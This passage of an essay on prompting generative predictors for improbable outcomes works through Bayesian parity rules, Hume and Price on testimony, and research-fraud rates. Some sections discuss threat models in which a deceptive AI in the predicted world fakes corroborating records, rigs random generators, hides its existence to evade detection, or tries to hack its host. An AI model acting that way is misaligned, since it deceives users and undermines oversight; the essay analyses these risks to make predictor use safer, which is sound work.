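The argument is convincing for jokes. A parodist can't make strangers analyse the parody seriously for a week, and usually doesn't want to, so each new observation is much less likely if the textbook is a joke. A parodist resembles the 95% of fabricators in the battery example who would have to get lucky with each laboratory separately.

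A deliberate deceiver wants all of these observations to appear and may be able to arrange them. Hubinger and colleagues treat this separately, as a major challenge. In their example, a prompt says that a full solution to alignment appears within a year, and the predictor may conclude that the most likely source of such a document is a deceptive AI trying to manipulate whoever reads the prediction. If that AI can also produce the analyses and the news reports, they are at least as likely under deception as under an honest solution. They may be more likely, since honest researchers often disagree and reporters miss important papers.

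Adding cameras can therefore make the textbook look much more serious while leaving mostly the dangerous fakes, because it can shift probability from the joke to the deceiver. Suppose that a joke is 100 times as likely as a deceiver before any extra observations, and that each observation appears with probability 0.02 for a joke and 1 for a deceiver. After two observations, the deceiver is 25 times as likely as the joke.

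### The "Alice" prompts

Jermyn's prompts about Alice show how corroboration is meant to work. Alice is supposedly a star researcher, but she may be an overconfident human or a deceptive machine. In the basic prompt of *Conditioning Generative Models*, she only introduces herself and answers a human researcher's questions in an interview.

Jermyn first tries to rule out the possibility that Alice is overconfident. The prompt now begins with an observation that she has proved 132 mathematical theorems, and includes each theorem with its proof. This is better than stating that she is good at mathematics, because a capable predictor can follow the proofs itself. Jermyn reasons that Alice's mathematical ability makes her less likely to be overconfident about alignment, to the extent that mathematical ability is correlated with ability in alignment.

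The 132 proofs are not independent evidence, though, because the user can include only proofs people already have, and someone who could copy one from a textbook could copy them all. Jermyn also points out that solving problems humans have already solved can't show that Alice is much more capable than the best humans.

The next version therefore uses unsolved problems. Alice claims to have solved 47 open problems in mathematics and alignment, and has written each solution both as a computer-checkable proof and in a form people can read. Three different proof-checking programs and seven well-regarded researchers have all confirmed that the solutions are correct. The user no longer needs to know any of the solutions, since others in the inferred world have checked them.

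Ten unanimous confirmations would be overwhelming evidence if they were independent, but even an ordinary mistake could mislead several checkers at once. For example, if somebody translated a problem into formal language incorrectly, all three programs could accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Jermyn himself raises the more serious objection that Alice could have taken over the world and manipulated all ten checkers, in which case having seven researchers would be no better than having one.

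Jermyn's remedy is to begin the interview by asking Alice for some of the proofs and to check them ourselves. This removes the common cause, because nothing Alice did to the checkers in her world can affect our checkers.

The remedy shows that the proofs are valid, but not that Alice is honest. A deceptive machine might be able to solve all 47 problems, in which case the ten confirmations and our own check would all be correct. Jermyn relies on other prompts to catch deception, such as those describing a world where a hostile AI would gain by revealing itself. With this kind of prompt, it is safest to use the proofs and ignore whatever else Alice recommends.

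A proof checker can't verify a battery report, so before paying for a bench test, a user might ask several language models to look for flaws in the predicted report. But the reviewers' errors may also have a common cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so that models don't count as correlated just because they are both accurate. The correlation was substantially higher for models that were individually accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. Replacing weak reviewers with strong ones could therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing reviews.

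### Confirmations in a single document

Corroboration can lose most of its benefit if the prompt puts the confirmations inside the report instead of in separate records. A fabricator can then claim that three laboratories confirmed the battery result by adding one sentence. Suppose that one fabricator in five does so, and that honest authors mention three confirmations whenever they have them. The likelihood ratio is then 0.512 / 0.2, or about 2.6, and only a third of the reports that claim three confirmations are real.

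The Alice prompts avoid part of this problem because Jermyn assumes a model that takes observations of the world separately from the text it continues. An ordinary language model receives both as text, and the same author could have written all of it. It is better to give the predictor each laboratory's report as a separate document, preferably with its own source label if the model was trained to use such labels.

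### Whether language models notice copies

All of these calculations assume a predictor that can tell ten laboratories from one laboratory and nine copies. Several recent experiments test whether language models can do this. These experiments use models trained to answer questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about how a predictor continues a document.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, models generally preferred governments to social media users as sources, but repetition reversed this preference. When *Whose Facts Win?* showed a social media user's table of facts twice, under the same username, beside a government's conflicting table, all 13 models preferred the repeated version. The average shift was about 30 percentage points. When the second copy came from a different user, the shift was about 34 points, so repeating the same source had nearly nine-tenths of the effect of adding a new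 one.

Another condition suggests that the models were responding to the repeated text. When two usernames appeared above a single table, so that two people agreed but the facts appeared only once, the average shift was only about 6 points and the models still preferred the government. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training one small model further and adding a prompt about credibility reduced the bias by up to 79%. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, which may have made them more susceptible.

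Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested newer models on problems with an exact answer. Two sources each issue three reports about a hidden fact, and each report is correct 65% of the time. The prompt states how strongly the errors of reports from the same source are correlated. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if the errors are completely dependent.

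Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol each came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two of 2,976 problems. Smaller or older models did much worse. When three agreeing reports were completely dependent, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of about 2.9 independent ones, Qwen2.5-32B 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B 5.5. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and often just repeated the probability it was given at the start.

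Telling a predictor to count only the first report from each source is not a reliable fix. When the reports were completely dependent, this instruction reduced Haiku's average squared error from 0.031 to 0.001. But when the reports were independent, it made Opus and Sol discard good evidence, and their error rose from almost zero to 0.044. Similarly, a user who tells a predictor to treat all the battery laboratories as one source could make it discard a real confirmation.

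The near-perfect results also depended on the prompt giving the exact correlation. In a smaller exploratory test, Shao and colleagues replaced it with a verbal description of how dependent the reports were. Opus then matched the answer based on full information in 319 of 998 problems, and Sol in 435. The lower scores don't necessarily show poor reasoning, because the models no longer had the numbers they needed. But this test is closer to the battery predictor's situation, since the predictor would have to judge for itself how many fabricators control every record.

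Recognising a shared origin may not be enough either. Shao and colleagues cite a 2026 study of medical evidence by Krishna, Harit and colleagues, in which models gave too much credit to several publications from the same trial. Models that could identify which publications belonged together did not always use this information.

If the predictor counts three reprints of one confirmation as confirmations from three laboratories, it will infer a fake less often than it should, and will more often write what it expects a working electrolyte to look like. That helps someone who only wants the predictor to infer a real success, but the recipe could still be wrong, especially if the model also overcounted repeated claims in its training text. It may have learned its battery chemistry partly from one false result that a hundred websites copied.

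## Asking only for outcomes likelier than a fake

A user can also ask for a less extreme result. Many more laboratories could honestly report that a cell kept 90% of its capacity after 2,000 cycles than after 5,000, while the number of fakes may hardly change.

The rule for choosing a target follows from the share of reported successes that are real, p / (p + f). For that share to be at least t, we need:

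p ≥ f × t / (1 − t)

For half of the reported successes to be real, p must equal f. This parity is only a minimum, because the other half are still fakes. For 95% to be real, the outcome must be 19 times as likely as a fake, and for 99%, it must be 99 times as likely. If f is 0.005, p must be at least 0.095 for 95% and 0.495 for 99%. The electrolyte's p is 0.001, a fifth of what parity requires.

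The table applies the rule to easier versions of the battery target. Its values of p are again illustrative, and f stays at 0.005.

| 90% of capacity after | Honest probability (p) | Real share of reported successes | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cycles | 0.2 | 98% | 2.3 |
| 2,000 cycles | 0.095 | 95% | 3.4 |
| 3,000 cycles | 0.02 | 80% | 5.6 |
| 4,000 cycles | 0.005 | 50% | 7.6 |
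| 5,000 cycles | 0.001 | 17% | 10.0 |

An easier target can't always solve the problem. A real success and a fake one can't both happen, so p and f add up to at most 1. If f is above 0.05, no target reaches 95%, not even one that every honest laboratory meets, so the user has to reduce f first.

The right margin depends on how much harm a fake would do. Someone who plans to test the recipe anyway would lose only a few weeks to a fake, and might reasonably accept a report that is more likely fake than real if a working electrolyte is valuable enough. They would need a much larger margin to act on the report without testing it.

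### How much selection the user can afford

The last column of the table measures how much the user is asking for. A condition with probability q uses log₂(1/q) bits of selection, and each bit halves the number of possible worlds that fit. With f = 0.005, the user reaches parity after 7.6 bits. Requiring odds of 19 to 1 uses 4.2 of those bits and leaves 3.4, enough to pick the best of about ten equally likely results. Requiring 99 to 1 leaves one bit, enough to pick the better of two.

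The original electrolyte needs 10 bits, which is 2.4 bits past parity. Further evidence can make up the difference, because a likelihood ratio of L adds log₂(L) bits. The trusted journal in the earlier example had a ratio of 10, which adds 3.3 bits, and one independent confirmation had a ratio of 40, which adds 5.3. If the two are independent of each other, together they raise the limit for a 95% share from 3.4 bits to 12, which is enough for the 5,000-cycle target.

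### Hume's maxim

An early form of this rule appears in David Hume's 1748 essay on miracles. He argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. When someone tells Hume that a dead man has come back to life, he compares the chance that this person is lying or mistaken (f) with the chance that it happened (p), and rejects the less likely of the two.

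Gillies (1991), in *A Bayesian proof of a humean principle*, proved a formal version of the maxim, in which the event must be more probable than a false report of it. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, agrees that this condition is necessary but points out that it is not sufficient. It falls short when people don't report everything that happens. Suppose 0.8% of laboratories succeed but keep half their successes secret. The event then has a probability of 0.008, which is above the f of 0.005, but p is only 0.004, so most reports are still fakes.

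Earman also gives the exact condition for a report to be more likely true than false:

P(event) > P(report | no event) × P(no event) / P(report | event)

Multiplying both sides by P(report | event) turns the left side into p and the right side into f, so this is the parity rule.

Earman argues in *Hume's Abject Failure* that the maxim, stated precisely, is just the tautology that testimony doesn't make a miracle credible unless it makes the miracle more probable than not. He quotes George Campbell, who answered Hume in 1762 and thought the maxim perfectly true but about the least significant truth anyone had ever announced so solemnly. Hume has defenders, and *Hume, miracles, and probabilities* offers a different interpretation in reply to Earman. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, calls both the meaning and the force of Hume's argument highly controversial.

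Whatever Hume meant, the parity rule is just Bayes' rule rearranged. It is still useful to someone writing a prompt, who will naturally think about how good the result would be but may never consider how often people fake such results.

### Price's lottery

Richard Price arranged the publication of the essay by Thomas Bayes that gave Bayes' rule its name. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, finds that Price wrote roughly half of the essay himself and took up the work to refute Hume on miracles. Price openly attacked Hume's position in a 1767 book.

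One of his objections was that people rightly believe reports of very improbable events all the time. In Earman's version of the example, a newspaper reports that ticket 11,423 has won the lottery. Suppose there are 50,000 tickets and the paper prints a wrong number one time in a hundred. The probability of a correct report of this number is about 0.00002, and that of a misprint is 0.01. A careless reader of Hume would conclude that a misprint is 500 times as likely and refuse to believe any lottery result.

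The mistake is to compare the probability of one particular number with the probability of any misprint. A misprint could produce any of the losing numbers, so it would produce 11,423 with a probability of about one in 50,000. The probability that the paper would falsely report this number is therefore about 0.0000002, and a true report of it is 99 times as likely. The reader should be 99% confident in the report, as the paper's record suggests, however many tickets there are.

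The parity rule needs the same care. If f counts every false record a fabricator might produce, the user has to multiply it by the chance that he would produce this very record:

f for this record = f for any false record × chance that a fabricator picks this one

The honest probability p must be for the same record as f, with every detail included. Adding an arbitrary detail to the prompt, such as the report's serial number, then lowers p and f by the same factor and does not change the odds.

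#### When the forger has a favourite

The lottery reader is safe because misprints don't favour any number. Earman notes that a printer is more likely to swap two digits than to print a random number. That changes which numbers people confuse, but it hardly matters unless misprints produce some numbers much more often than others.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrates this in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* with an urn containing a thousand numbers and a witness who lies one time in ten. The witness announces that number 79 was drawn. If his false reports are spread evenly over the other numbers, the announcement is 90% likely to be true. But suppose he has bet on 79 and names it every time he lies. In a million draws, 79 comes up 1,000 times and he reports it truthfully 900 times. He also announces it falsely in a tenth of the other 999,000 draws, or 99,900 times,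 so his announcement is true only one time in 112.

Alongside the numbered tickets, Laplace's *De la probabilité des témoignages* treats an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones, which gives the same figure without any bet. A witness who is wrong about the colour one time in ten will report white for a tenth of the black balls drawn, because white is the only other colour. A report of white is therefore less credible the rarer white balls are.

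A claimed battery breakthrough is more like the white ball than the lottery ticket. Suppose that one laboratory in 20 would publish a false claim about its cells, and that one in ten of those claims would be that a cell kept 90% of its capacity after 5,000 cycles. Multiplying these gives the same f as before, 0.005. If fabricators instead chose evenly among 1,000 possible claims, f would be 0.00005. The real success would then be 20 times as likely as the fake, and 95% of the reports would be genuine, even though the chance of a real success and the number of frauds had not changed.

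Users are therefore better off asking for results that few people want to fake. A report that a battery cell kept 63% of its capacity is specific and fairly improbable, but nobody gains much by inventing it. Unfortunately, users usually want the same results as everyone else, so people tend to have a reason to fake any result worth asking for.

Although Price thought that improbability does not in itself weaken testimony, he too conceded that miracles tempt people to deceive, because they appeal to religious passion and the love of wonder. Earman thinks this concession is enough to restate Hume's case. If a miracle has a probability of one in a hundred million, a believer's report makes it credible only if she would report it falsely even more rarely than that, and enthusiasts are surely not that reliable.

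But Earman doesn't think this settles every case, because witnesses differ. Believers who regard miracles as unnecessary to faith, and who want to keep false ones out of the record, might seldom report one by mistake. A battery report from a company that had hoped to prove its rival's electrolyte useless would have a similarly low f. Earman concludes that for any given witness, some story is too improbable to believe from that witness, but it doesn't follow that some story is too improbable to believe from anyone.

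### An AI that can meet any condition

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, by James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger, derives a limit on how improbable a condition may be if the world the predictor infers might contain an AI that fakes whatever the user asks for.

They assume that this AI foresees the condition and can always make it true. It might do so because it suspects it is inside a prediction. Faking a thousand years of research would take it little effort if it already controlled the world, and might gain it influence in the world of whoever copied the research. They also assume that a single manipulated output is enough for the user to lose everything. They call a world without a manipulative AI "natural."

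If the condition has probability x in a natural world, it therefore raises the odds of manipulation by the factor of 1/x given earlier:

odds of manipulation = odds(manipulative AI) / x

Now compare this with whatever the user would do without the predictor. If that alternative has odds(success) of working, the odds that it fails are 1 / odds(success). Running the prediction is pointless if manipulation is more likely than the alternative's failure, which happens when:

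x < odds(manipulative AI) × odds(success by other means)

Suppose the odds are 0.01 for the AI and 1/4 for the alternative, so the alternative works 20% of the time. The limit is then 0.01 × 1/4 = 0.0025, or one in 400. Among 10,000 natural worlds and 100 manipulated ones, a condition with a probability of one in 400 leaves 25 natural worlds and all 100 manipulated ones, so the prediction comes from a natural world 20% of the time. Even if every natural world's answer were perfect, the user would do no better than with the alternative.

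This limit is lower than parity, which would require x to be at least 0.01. A user whose other plans will probably fail has less to lose, so they can risk using an output that is more likely fake than real. The limit rises as the alternative improves, reaching 0.04 when the alternative has an 80% chance of success (odds of 4).

Lucassen and Hubinger treat the limit as a point at which a plan is certainly bad, and expect sensible users to stay far above it. The limit assumes that a natural prediction always succeeds and that manipulation is no worse than any other failure. The second assumption may be true if the alternative is a catastrophe caused by some other AI, but it is plainly false for a battery company.

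Their argument is quite favourable to prediction above the limit. Suppose a plan has a 20% chance of succeeding naturally. Conditioning on its success leaves 2,000 of the 10,000 natural worlds and the 100 manipulated ones, so the user gets a natural answer 95% of the time, whereas carrying out the plan in reality would work only 20% of the time.

### Choosing the condition at random

Jermyn raised the objection that the AI might have to guess the condition. In the same comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, he proposed that users write ten equally good conditions and pick one at random, so the AI would have at most a one in ten chance of guessing right. He thought there might even be 1,000 weather patterns that would each shift the politics of the inferred world in a useful direction.

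This is Price's argument applied to the AI, which now has only a small chance of producing this exact record. Lucassen replied with an example in which the honest probability also falls.

Suppose a helpful event has a natural probability of 1/4. Conditioning on it makes manipulation four times as likely relative to a natural world. Now suppose there are four such events and the user picks one at random. The AI has to guess which one, so the chosen event has a probability of 1/4 in either kind of world, and conditioning on it doesn't change the odds of manipulation. But the four events have to be mutually exclusive, or the AI could bring about several at once, and four mutually exclusive events with a probability of 1/4 each cover every possibility. One of them was going to happen anyway, so the user could have had the benefit without conditioning on anything.

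In Lucassen's second case, each event has a natural probability of 1/8. The AI still guesses right a quarter of the time, so the odds of manipulation double. Conditioning on "one of these four events happens", which has a probability of 1/2, would also double the odds, so picking an event at random was no better than using this vaguer prompt.

Jermyn accepted this and returned to the essay's advice to use the broadest sufficient condition. Lucassen agreed but wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomisation, since it might still bring a benefit without a tradeoff in more complicated cases. Their exchange covers only an AI that anticipates the user. Randomising does nothing against someone who commits battery fraud without knowing that predictors exist.

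Hubinger and colleagues consider a different use of chance, in which the improbable event is itself random. They want to predict a world where nobody acts on the predictor's output, because acting on a prediction can make it come true. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a world where they do might look suspicious. But people could commit in advance to ignoring it whenever a quantum random number generator produces a certain number, and the user could then condition on that number.

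If nobody can influence the generator, an AI is no more likely than anyone else to get the number, so conditioning on it doesn't favour manipulation, however improbable the number is. But the prompt can establish only that a record shows the number, and an AI may have broken into the generator or deceived people about how it works. If the number had a one-in-a-million chance of coming up, and the predictor gives the same chance to an AI having rigged the generator to produce it, the two explanations are equally likely. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect that this conditional would in practice still make a deceptive AI more likely.

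### A forger that may already exist

Prompts that describe a delay to AI, such as the destruction of chip factories, can't rule out a powerful AI that already exists. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if such an AI can fake any observation, no condition on the future can make the probability that it wrote the output lower than the predictor's probability that it exists now. If a condition is less probable than the AI's present existence, the user should expect the output to come from the AI more often than not.

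They think the floor could be quite high by the time anyone builds a powerful enough predictor, if only because no lab knows exactly what its competitors have made. The floor is correspondingly lower if the AI would sometimes fail to anticipate or meet the condition.

Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 0.0001 to there being a hidden AI that would plant the battery report. This is so much smaller than the f of 0.005 from ordinary fabricators that it makes no practical difference at first. But better sources and more confirmations remove only the ordinary fakes. Even with all of those gone, p would have to be at least 19 × 0.0001 = 0.0019 for real successes to have a 95% share. The electrolyte's p of 0.001 would give only 91%.

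One way to lower the floor is to train a predictor only on old data and ask it about the period before the present. It would then estimate the probability of a hidden AI as an informed observer would have at the time, when AI systems were weaker. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this discards a lot of useful data and restricts what the user can ask. Training on recent data and then asking about an altered past is also risky, because the training data includes what really happened. The predictor might infer that somebody manipulated the past, or that the text is fiction.

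The paper also offers a more hopeful possibility. A predictor faced with a surprisingly good piece of alignment research might infer that unstated parts of the world are different too, and that the whole field is further along than it is in reality. The research would be less surprising in such a world. This would limit how strange the inferred world could become, and so how much an ambitious prompt raises the probability that a hidden AI wrote the research.

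For batteries, the predictor might infer a world in which electrolyte research is ten years ahead. If it treats the prompt as evidence about the actual world, p already includes the chance that the field is secretly ahead, and the user can't count that chance twice. The inference helps only if the predictor instead treats the prompt as a request to imagine a more advanced world. Hubinger and colleagues say the predictor could treat the prompt this way, but they don't claim that it will.

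### Asking for less

The simplest response is to ask for less. As a last resort, Hubinger and colleagues consider accepting that it is unsafe to ask a predictor for anything better than a human would probably produce. Users would then use conditioning only for tasks below that level and would need other methods for harder ones.

At any level, they also advise never asking for more than the model can deliver. A prompt for "a full solution to the AI alignment problem" makes an AI author more probable even if the model can't write a solution, in which case the user has taken on the extra risk for no benefit. An overambitious prompt will often get the model's best work, but a more modest one could have done so at lower risk.

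To find the right level, they suggest listing conditionals from most to least likely, testing the results of each in order, and stopping when the results no longer improve. For the battery, the user could start with a prompt for 1,000 cycles, make cells from the predicted recipes and see how long they last, then repeat this for 2,000 cycles, and so on. If the cells from the 3,000-cycle prompt last no longer than those from the 2,000-cycle prompt, the model has probably reached the limit of its ability in chemistry, and asking for 5,000 would mainly increase the share of fakes from 5% to 83%.

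The procedure depends on a good measure of results. If the user judges the reports by how impressive they look, results will seem to improve all the way down the list, since a fake 5,000-cycle report looks better than an honest 2,000-cycle one.

Asking a predictor for only part of a solution can lower the overall chance of success. Lucassen and Hubinger consider a plan with two independent steps, an easy one that works 90% of the time and a hard one that works 10% of the time. With the same 10,000 natural and 100 manipulated worlds, conditioning on both steps leaves 900 natural worlds, and the user gets a good answer 90% of the time. Conditioning only on the hard step leaves 1,000 natural worlds and raises the chance of a good answer to 91%. But the user must then do the easy step in reality, where it fails one time in ten, so the overall chance of success falls to 82%.

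So if a step is likely to succeed anyway, including it in the condition adds very little selection. The calculation assumes that the model can write out the whole solution. If it can produce only the hard step, the advice not to ask for more than the model can produce takes priority.

### The risk over many draws

A risk that is acceptable for one prediction may not be acceptable for a hundred. In the example of the staffed team with logged tests, fakes made up 0.2% of all reports. If each report is an independent draw, the chance of at least one fake among 100 is:

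1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

After 500 draws it is 63%. To keep it below 5% over 100 draws, the user would need a risk of about 0.05% per draw.

This is tolerable for battery reports, because one fake among 100 wastes some time but doesn't affect the other 99. The accumulated risk matters more if one manipulated output could cause a disaster. Hubinger and colleagues raise it as an objection to splitting alignment research into many short predictions. If each prediction has a risk r of being manipulated, a user can run only about 1/r predictions before expecting a manipulated one, or 500 if r is 0.2%.

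The risk grows this way only if the draws are independent from the user's point of view. Suppose the predictor has inferred whether manipulative AIs exist, but the user doesn't know and puts the chance at 0.2%. Then either all of the outputs come from such an AI or none do, and the risk stays at 0.2% after 100 draws. If the predictor is uncertain instead, each draw carries a separate 0.2% risk, and the total reaches 18%. In practice both are likely to be uncertain, which puts the total somewhere in between.

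Lucassen and Hubinger point out that a manipulative AI could exploit this. A predictor trained on the internet has only the evidence that reaches the internet, so the AI could keep the predictor uncertain by hiding evidence that it exists. The AI's average chance of appearing in a prediction would stay the same, but its appearances would be less correlated across predictions, so a user who sampled many would be more likely to encounter it at least once.

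Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking similar questions repeatedly and taking the majority answer. If the user asks 100 yes-or-no questions about electrolytes, draws three answers to each, and 0.2% of answers are independently manipulated, the chance that manipulation decides any of the majorities is only about 0.1%. However, the user now has 300 answers instead of 100, which raises the chance that at least one is manipulated to 45%. Voting therefore helps against wrong answers but makes things worse if producing or reading a single manipulated answer is dangerous in itself, for example because the predicted AI would try to hack the computer it runs on.

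## Estimating how likely the outcome and its fabrication are

To apply the parity rule for how large p must be compared with f, a user needs the predictor's own estimates of both. The predictor writes the report, so its estimates determine how often it infers an honest laboratory, no matter how well informed the user is.

### When the user and the predictor disagree

The nuclear war prompt that Hubinger and colleagues suggest as a way to delay AI is risky if the predictor assigns the war a much lower probability than the user does. Suppose the user puts the war at 1 in 100 and the predictor puts it at 1 in 100,000, while both put the chance of a hidden AI that would fake news of a war at 1 in 10,000. The AI is then present in about 1% of the worlds with such news by the user's figures, but in 91% by the predictor's. The output depends on the predictor's figures, so it will come from the AI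 about nine times in ten even if the user is right about the war.

The same can happen with the battery. A predictor that has learned a lot of chemistry might infer that the new electrolyte slowly breaks down, and put p at 0.0001 instead of 0.001. With f at 0.005, real successes would make up 2% of reported successes instead of 17%. If the predictor put p at 0.01, the share would be 67%.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* points out that a predictor estimates how likely a manipulative AI is from its training text. Developers could lower that estimate by leaving out text that makes such an AI seem likely, though the model would become less capable. Leaving out every account of battery fraud would likewise lower f, but the predictor would then have less evidence about which published claims were false, and might use false ones in its recipes.

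The essay also warns that conditioning on anything close to its limit on improbability would require "extraordinary confidence in the accuracy of your forecasts".

### Asking for a forecast

The easiest way to learn the predictor's probabilities is to ask for them. Hubinger and colleagues think this should work for future events but could be much harder for a counterfactual present, such as a world in which a laboratory published the electrolyte last year. A user can compare forecasts of future events with what later happens. A well-informed model should give the counterfactual a probability of zero, because no such paper appeared, but the user needs to know what the model would infer from a document that describes such a paper as published.

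A further problem with a model that has only been pretrained is that it answers a question with whatever number the author of a document like the prompt would probably write. If the prompt resembles a company's brochure, the model will give the company's forecast.

Even a model trained to answer questions may state a probability that differs from the one it uses to predict text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on documents asserting false statements, usually one statement at a time. They tried to predict which of 24 statements the model would come to treat as true, using its responses before this training. Its ratings of each statement's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this only weakly. The probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers consistent with the false statement predicted it much better, with an r² near 0.6 on most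 measures, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The sample is small, and the study predicted the success of training, not the frequency of real events. Still, the result suggests that a model's ratings leave out some of the information in its probabilities.

### Counting draws

A user can avoid asking by drawing many reports from a prompt that leaves the result open, and counting how many describe the event. If the event has probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives:

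n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q

A user needs about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing an event whose probability is one in a thousand. If the event doesn't appear in 3,000 draws, the user can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about one in a thousand. One sighting gives a very rough estimate of the probability, and the user needs around 100 sightings to measure it to within about 20%.

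| Event (illustrative figures) | Probability | Draws to see it once (95% confidence) | Draws for about 100 sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any claim of success | 0.006 | 500 | 17,000 |
| Real success | 0.001 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| Report planted by a hidden AI | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

Real and fake claims of success look alike, so only their total is easy to count. Counting the planted reports would also be dangerous if reading one could do harm, since 30,000 draws would contain three of them on average.

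The model has to sample at its ordinary settings. Many users adjust a model to favour likely words, which makes rare results appear less often than its unadjusted probabilities imply.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that need less computation. They used small models that always output their most probable next token (a word or part of a word), and estimated how often random inputs would produce a particular token. One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, then corrects the estimate for having oversampled those inputs. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolates to the rare case. Both beat simple counting, and importance sampling did best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) works with probabilities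 between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where simple counting is infeasible because a one-in-a-billion output would appear only about three times in three billion samples.

A battery report is much harder to handle than a single token, but a user could apply the same idea. Among the million hypothetical laboratories, 5% have staffed teams and logged tests, and claims of success are twice as common there as among all laboratories. If the user measured the rate of claims in that 5% and multiplied it by 0.05, the result would be 0.0006, but the true rate for all laboratories is 0.006. The estimate would include half of the real successes but only 2% of the fakes, because most fakes come from laboratories outside the sample. To estimate f, the user has to sample the laboratories where fabricators work.

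### Reading the probability of the text

A language model assigns a probability to each next word, so a user with access to these probabilities can multiply them to get the exact probability of a passage without drawing samples. But this is the probability of one wording. If each word in a twenty-word sentence has a probability of one half, the sentence has a probability of about one in a million, even if the event it describes is certain.

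To get the probability of the event being reported, the user would have to add up every text that reports it:

P(event reported) = P(wording 1) + P(wording 2) + …

Nobody can list all the ways to write that a battery lasted. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) found that having several possible wordings causes problems even for short answers. "Computer" and "PC" can express the same answer, but each takes probability from the other, so a wrong answer with only one common wording can score higher. The paper's correction reweights each answer by how likely it is in that kind of task generally. This helps rank answers but does not give the probability of an event.

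*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) separates the message from the string of words that expresses it. A string's probability depends on how likely the possible messages are and on whether the writer expresses them grammatically. A clumsy sentence about an ordinary result can therefore be less probable than a smooth sentence about a miracle.

A user can reduce the problem by forcing a choice between two words. Suppose the prompt asks whether the cell was "durable" or "fragile", and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.35, leaving 0.35 for other words. If enough of that remainder is on synonyms of "durable", the model gives a durable cell the higher total probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition that rules this out: the total probability of all other words must be smaller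 than the gap between the top two answers. A prompt that produced 0.60 and 0.38 would meet it, with 0.02 left over and a gap of 0.22.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested whether models could tell real things from invented ones by asking whether something was real or fictional and comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They averaged the result over three wordings and three sets of instructions to make it depend less on phrasing.

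A forced choice at the end of a battery report would still measure p + f, because both an honest author and a fabricating one would write that the cell was durable.

### Separating real successes from fakes

The user can separate p from f by having the predictor continue past the report. Suppose each prompt says that a second laboratory will repeat any successful test and publish whatever it finds. As before, let that laboratory confirm 80% of real successes and 2% of fakes. If it confirms a share c of all claimed successes, then:

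real share = (c − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02)

With the usual p and f, it would confirm 15% of the claims, and the formula correctly returns 17%. The user never has to decide whether any particular report is genuine.

Collecting 100 claims would require about 17,000 reports, and even then chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from 8% to 26%. The method also fails if the user is wrong about how often the predictor's laboratories confirm a fake. For example, if 5% of fabricators control every record, the formula gives 22%, because the second laboratory confirms more fakes than the user assumed. To learn the two confirmation rates, the user could give the predictor old reports that later turned out to be sound or false, provided they are obscure enough that the predictor hasn't memorised the outcomes.

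### How often people fabricate results

The user can compare the predictor's f with real figures on fabrication. Most of these figures come from surveys of scientists or studies of fake papers, which measure different things.

Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, pooled surveys that asked scientists about research misconduct. About 2% admitted that they had fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once (1.97%, 95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%). The figure was 14% when the surveys asked about other researchers, though several respondents may have had the same colleague in mind. *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* points out that most of the studies in the review came from the United States, none came from a low- or middle-income country, and the newest data dated from 2005.

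A later national survey in the Netherlands found higher rates. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* reports that 4.3% of researchers admitted to fabrication and 4.2% to falsification in the previous three years. The survey had 6,813 respondents and used randomised response, in which chance determines some of the answers, so a "yes" doesn't expose the person who gave it. This may have made people more willing to admit misconduct. Researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct committed less of it. This is consistent with strict journal checks lowering f, but the survey can't show that the checks are the cause.

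The share of papers that are fabricated can differ from the share of researchers who fabricate. Suppose 4.3% of researchers each fabricate one paper in three years, and every researcher is an author on ten papers in that time. If each paper has one author, 0.43% of papers are fabricated. If each paper has five authors and only one of them fabricates, the share is 2.15%, because the same number of researchers produces a fifth as many papers.

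#### Paper mills

Paper mills fabricate research manuscripts for paying customers. *Fake publications in biomedical science* estimates that 5.8% of biomedical papers in 2023, or about 107,800 articles, were fake. That is 19 times the number of biomedical retractions that year. Other estimates differ a good deal. *Estimating scientific coherence using population-level indicators and research production data* cites a range of 1.5% to 5% for the world's literature. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* cites more than 400,000 suspected articles over 20 years. The publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers after buying the company Hindawi.

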